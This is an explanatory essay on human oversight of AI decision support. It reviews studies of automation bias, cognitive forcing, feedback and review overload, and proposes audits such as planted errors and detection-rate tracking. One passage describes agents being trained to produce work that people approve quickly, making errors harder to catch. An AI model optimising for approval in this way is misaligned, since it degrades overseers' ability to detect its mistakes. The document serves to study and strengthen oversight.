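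MIT's announcement, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Life Science Network), presents as a key finding the danger that people don't realise an AI is repeating what they already know. That finding is about the model. In the experiment, people did much better with AI and would have gained more by following GPT-4o more often. A simulated rule that followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with people's 70%, raised accuracy by 2.6 points. A similar rule for Llama lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because people could read Llama's reasoning and spot its mistakes, while the rule used only confidence and average accuracy.

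The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger where the person and the AI system look at the same data. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities of disease. The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they did not become more accurate, judged against the opinions of five experienced specialists.

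The average combined two opposite effects. The AI's figures helped when they showed disease was very unlikely and did harm when they were in the middle range. In the explanation that best fits the data, radiologists gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, much as in Kong and colleagues' study, and treated its evidence as independent of their own.

People can misread a middling probability from an AI. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 40%. The AI gives 30%. Compared with the usual 10%, that looks like a second warning, so the radiologist raises the estimate. But the AI's figure already takes the same shadow into account and is lower than the radiologist's, so the radiologist should probably lower the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern in the middle range, where radiologists raised their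 estimates although the best use of both sources would have lowered them.

Radiologists were, however, more accurate when they also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Similarly, the officer would learn more from the sister's letter than from the bank statement, which the housing software has already used to classify the woman's income as too high. If the officer reaches the same conclusion from the statement, the agreement adds little, since both results count the €400.

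## Arranging the review so that the person can still judge

An officer with the sister's letter open on the screen can still approve the refusal. They may have decided when they read the draft, or they may have 60 more claims to finish before going home. Whether reviewers use good information depends partly on how the organisation arranges the work, including when the recommendation appears, what reviewers learn afterwards, and how much time they have.

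### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. In one design, people gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the system's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

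| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the system got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. But people without AI did far better on the same meals, so the wrong suggestions still did a lot of harm. Forcing brought no significant gain across all the meals. Judging from the averages, people in the forcing designs were right on about 67% of the meals the system got right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once, and this difference offset most of the benefit.

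The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. It also leaves open who benefits from forcing. On the first step alone, people who enjoy mental effort and those who enjoy it less gained about equally. When people also had to choose the best replacement, only those who enjoy mental effort clearly gained.

A recent trial with doctors was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but its recommendations were right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five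 of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer.

With the system's help, people's accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong, so accuracy there equals the share of errors people caught. People who saw the recommendation first caught 65%, and people who answered first caught 52%. The difference has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the trial does not establish that answering first does harm, but it gives no sign that it helps.

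Tiredness probably doesn't explain the decline, because in the group that answered first, initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. These participants often had the right answer and gave it up. They also became less confident in their initial answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants who disagreed with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves instead of the system. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked about changes.

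The results may have differed because the meals were easier to check. The system listed the ingredients it had recognised, and anyone could compare the list with the photograph. The doctors saw only "normal" or "abnormal" and had to listen to the same sound again to check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure that fits this explanation. In an experiment with 373 people, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Those judgements are also hard to check. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and none tested this explanation.

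Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

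A system can also direct attention without recommending an answer. INSEAD Knowledge describes a study in which players of a game either received a recommended move or were told only that the current decision was critical. The warning improved that decision less than the recommendation did, but players who received it made better moves afterwards. The housing software would similarly mark a claim as needing care, perhaps because it contains a letter, and leave the decision to the officer.

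Even if answering first does not improve decisions, the city could ask officers for a first answer on a small share of claims to measure the software's effect. If their first answers stay accurate while their final answers get worse, the software is doing harm, and the city would learn this without waiting for officers to notice.

### Telling reviewers whether they were right

The heart-sound trial, as described, gave no feedback after each recording, so participants could discover the system's failure only by trusting their own ears. Most experiments on explanations have the same gap. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants the right answer after each case in any condition. A typical study had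 a single session of about 30 cases and no practice.

They then compared results with and without such feedback. As in the original analysis, each figure measures how many standard deviations better or worse the person and system did together than the better of the two did alone.

| | Number of results | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
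| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The loss without feedback is fairly well established, but the gain with feedback is not, since its interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues favor the interpretation that people need to see how cases turn out before they can learn which of a system's reasons to believe. For example, an officer who sees several refusals overturned because the software had counted loans would start to look for loans in its list of transfers.

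However, none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks on which people could contribute more. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study features one at a time, but they acknowledge that only an experiment could establish the cause.

In the experiments described earlier, Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both gave participants feedback after every answer, but explanations still did not clearly improve accuracy. Feedback may therefore be necessary for learning from explanations in some tasks, but not enough on its own.

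Feedback at work is also slower and more selective than in a laboratory. The city hears about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later, and people who receive money by mistake rarely complain. An officer who learned only from appeals would get better at avoiding wrongful refusals but not at spotting wrongful payments. To give officers feedback on both kinds of error, the city has to work out the right answers itself for some of the claims that nobody disputes.

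### Making room for "I don't know"

Reviewers sometimes cannot tell whether a recommendation is right. If the form offers only "accept" and "reject", they have to guess. But adding a "cannot tell" button may not be enough.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the language model nearly always got wrong. In the third experiment participants could ask for the model's advice, and in the fourth it appeared automatically. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

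| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI almost stopped declining to answer, even though they answered fewer questions correctly. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with advice available.

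Putting money at stake helped a little. Participants who could lose money asked for advice less often and got more questions right when AI was available. But by the figures in the second row, people with AI still lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without it, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues do not know whether the effect would be as large with a system that is usually right. With such a system, declining less often would be reasonable in most cases, and the harm would be limited to cases where the system is wrong. Reviewers, unlike these participants, also have a file to consult. The experiments do show that people can stop using an option to abstain even though it is still on the screen.

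How often people ask for someone else's judgment also depends on what they lose by asking. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment in which managers reviewed documents that contained errors and could ask for a further review. In the control group, 98% did so when it was free and 45% when it was costly. If referring a claim counts against an officer's daily total, the city should expect few referrals. If it doesn't, the senior officer may receive nearly every claim.

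A workable compromise is to let officers refer a claim without penalty but ask them to write down what they could not settle, such as "the letter says this is a loan, but the sister pays the same sum every month". The note gives the next person a question to answer, and writing it takes long enough to discourage officers from referring claims out of habit. The city can also count how many wrong recommendations officers refer, since a referral stops an error only if the second person finds it.

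### When reviewers prefer not to look

Some reviewers would rather not see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real $10,000 loans. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 participants compared pairs of unemployed applicants. In each pair, an AI system rated one applicant low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow its recommendation or approve both loans, and could choose whether to see the reasons for the rating.

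*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the system's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants who would earn a bonus if the borrower repaid were more likely than others to look at the ratings and to avoid the explanations, which could reveal that the system had penalised applicants for their race or sex. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, this group skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants without the bonus.

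The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants were not simply saving time. When people did see that the system penalised non-white or female borrowers, they were more likely to override its recommendation, and overriding it could reduce their bonus. Avoiding the explanation let them keep following the system without finding out whether it was fair.

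In a second experiment, participants misjudged the value of an explanation even though no conflict of interest was involved. The system rated an applicant as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would now be misleading. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning.

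A housing officer who has read the sister's letter could easily make the same mistake. The letter changes the decision only if the software counted the €400 as income, which the officer can check in the list of transfers it counted. But the letter seems to answer the question, so the officer may not check. When a claim includes a letter, the software should therefore show the list without being asked. In Harvard Business Review, Chan similarly advises organisations not to leave the use of explanations entirely to individual choice when people gain by not looking.

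The city should also check whether its incentives discourage careful review. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of claims closed has a reason to accept the system's output quickly, and a manager who has promised savings has a reason not to ask why refusals have risen. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who reviews a system's work not benefit from approving it.

The name an organisation gives an AI system might affect how carefully people check its work. In the experiment that Krass describes, some managers believed that an AI team member called Alex-3 had written the documents, while others believed that an unnamed AI tool had. This made no significant difference overall. But among managers whose organisations already treated AI agents as employees, those reviewing Alex-3's work checked 16% less intensively. The city loses nothing by calling its system "the software",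 although this result comes from one subgroup and needs repeating.

### When there is too much to review

An officer with five hours a day for 100 claims has three minutes for each, just enough to check a list of transfers. If the software doubles the number of drafts, the officer has 90 seconds for each, and can either check half of them properly or skim them all.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes this worse over time. Agents produce more plans, actions and text than anyone can follow, and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. As the agent does more of the work, its overseers get less practice and lose some of the skill needed to catch mistakes. Developers may then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train the next version to produce work that people approve quickly, which would make errors even harder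 to notice.

This argument draws on research on automation, laboratory studies and workers' accounts, but nobody has followed one group of reviewers through the whole sequence. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge a document, while someone overseeing an agent has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise the agent's actions. The reply is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how much skill people lose or how quickly.

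The best data on workload come from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, output per developer had doubled. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

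| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed roughly tripled too, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

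These figures support what Mitchell and colleagues argue about volume, but they do not show that reviewers lost skill or deferred to AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were about as likely to get a human review as the others and drew slightly more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, also found that reviewers paid less attention to all code. By June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for pull requests written with AI, and to 46% for the rest. In that study, AI-written code was less likely to be reviewed, typically by about 8 percentage points. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors to open-source projects closed, without an explicit review, most pull requests that people wrote with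 AI.

For long agent tasks, Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving people's attention for the decisions that need it. Suppose the city's software becomes an agent that gathers documents, updates the claimant's record, drafts a decision and sends it. If the officer had to approve all 40 steps, they would probably click through them quickly. The agent could instead complete the reversible steps, run automatic checks on dates and sums, and present all the changes together. It would then stop before sending the decision letter, because the officer cannot take it back. These proposals are sensible, but their effect on error detection is still untested.

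### What a low reversal rate can show

At the software company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly as output doubled. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. These results are not enough to conclude that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

But people undo a change only after someone has found a fault in it, and they often repair the fault instead. The rate therefore depends on three things:

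reversal rate = share of accepted changes that are wrong × share of those that someone finds × share of those found that people undo

In the made-up example below, the number of errors quadruples but the reversal rate stays the same, because people find a smaller share of the errors.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong changes among them | 40 | 160 |
| Wrong changes that someone finds | 20 | 40 |
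| Changes that people undo | 10 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | 1% | 1% |

A steady reversal rate is good evidence against large numbers of obvious faults, since these would surface even if the review were superficial. He et al. draw roughly this conclusion from their data, and note that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A steady rate cannot show that the review is catching errors, because the rate would also be low if the review caught nothing but the system was usually right or its mistakes took years to surface.

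The housing office's count of successful appeals is a similar figure. A low count might mean that the refusals were correct, or that claimants did not understand them, missed the deadline or gave up. Wrongful payments would hardly appear in it.

### Checking a working review

To find out whether officers catch errors, the city has to look for unreported errors. Suppose ten officers review 2,000 claims a month, accepting 1,800 recommendations and rejecting 200. The city could run four checks.

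| Step | What the city does | Warning sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Each officer receives four test claims a month with a wrong recommendation. | Officers catch nearly all of them, while rechecks of real claims keep finding missed errors. |
| Give feedback | Officers soon learn the right answer and which document settles it. | Officers reject more right recommendations along with more wrong ones. |
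| Sample accepted claims | A senior officer redoes 100 a month, chosen at random. | The senior officer almost never disagrees, but claimants win appeals on claims that passed the recheck. |
| Track detection over time | The city reports the error detection rate every quarter, next to the acceptance of right recommendations. | The rate jumps about with no trend, or stays level only because the test claims have become familiar. |

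**Planting errors.** The city can make test claims from old ones whose correct outcome it knows. The software must remove them before anyone sends a letter or a payment, and officers should know that some claims are tests, but not which ones. The method is simple, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that nobody has published such a test of the people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies. It proposes planting flaws across all the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. It also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to its repair, since finding a wrong payment is less useful after the money has gone.

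The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones and include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The reviewers together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. People also tend to overlook what is missing. A test claim could therefore leave out the check for loans instead of adding a transfer twice.

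The city should record doubts as well as decisions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% for correct ratings. An officer who notices a problem but still approves the claim needs different help from one who never noticed. The first officer may need more authority or an easier way to refer the claim.

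Forty test claims a month are enough to track the team's performance but not each officer's. If the team catches 60% of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points for one month and 9 for three months. For one officer with 12 test claims in three months, the margin is about 28 points, so a ranking of officers would mostly reflect luck. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could turn such monitoring into surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of its purpose.

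**Giving feedback.** Officers need feedback on correct recommendations too. If they hear only about planted errors, they will think the software fails more often than it does, and may start rejecting good drafts. The city can avoid this by including some test claims with correct recommendations and sharing the results of the senior officer's rechecks. Comparing acceptance rates for correct and incorrect recommendations shows whether officers have learned to tell them apart or have just become more suspicious.

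**Sampling accepted claims.** The senior officer should work from the file without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision, which could influence the result. The sample should include claims on which the software was very confident, because officers are least likely to have opened those. Suppose 4 of the 100 claims turn out to be wrong. That suggests about 72 errors among the 1,800 accepted. If the senior officer also checks the 200 rejected recommendations and finds that 108 of them really were wrong, then

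error detection rate = 108 ÷ (108 + 72) = 60%

This estimate comes from real errors, so the city can compare it with the result for planted ones. One month's sample is too small to rely on, since the true rate could be from about 38% to 84%. After six similar months, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Even if the senior officer finds no errors in 100 sampled claims, up to 3% of the accepted claims, or 54 a month, could still be wrong.

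**Tracking detection over time.** The same samples give the software's own error rate, here 180 in 2,000, or 9%. The city needs to track this rate itself, because most of the doctors in the heart-sound trial did not notice when a system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. It should also track how long reviews take. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Either could also mean that officers have become more efficient, so the city should compare these signs with the detection rate before drawing a conclusion.

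The right response to a falling detection rate depends on what else has changed. If the number of claims per officer has risen, the city can reduce it or limit full reviews to fewer claims. If the workload is the same, officers may need a break from reviewing, or they may need to decide some claims without the software to stay in practice. If the software's error rate has also risen, the head of the unit can take the software out of use until someone finds the cause. The city should set the levels that trigger these responses before the review begins, so that nobody can choose them to excuse a bad result.
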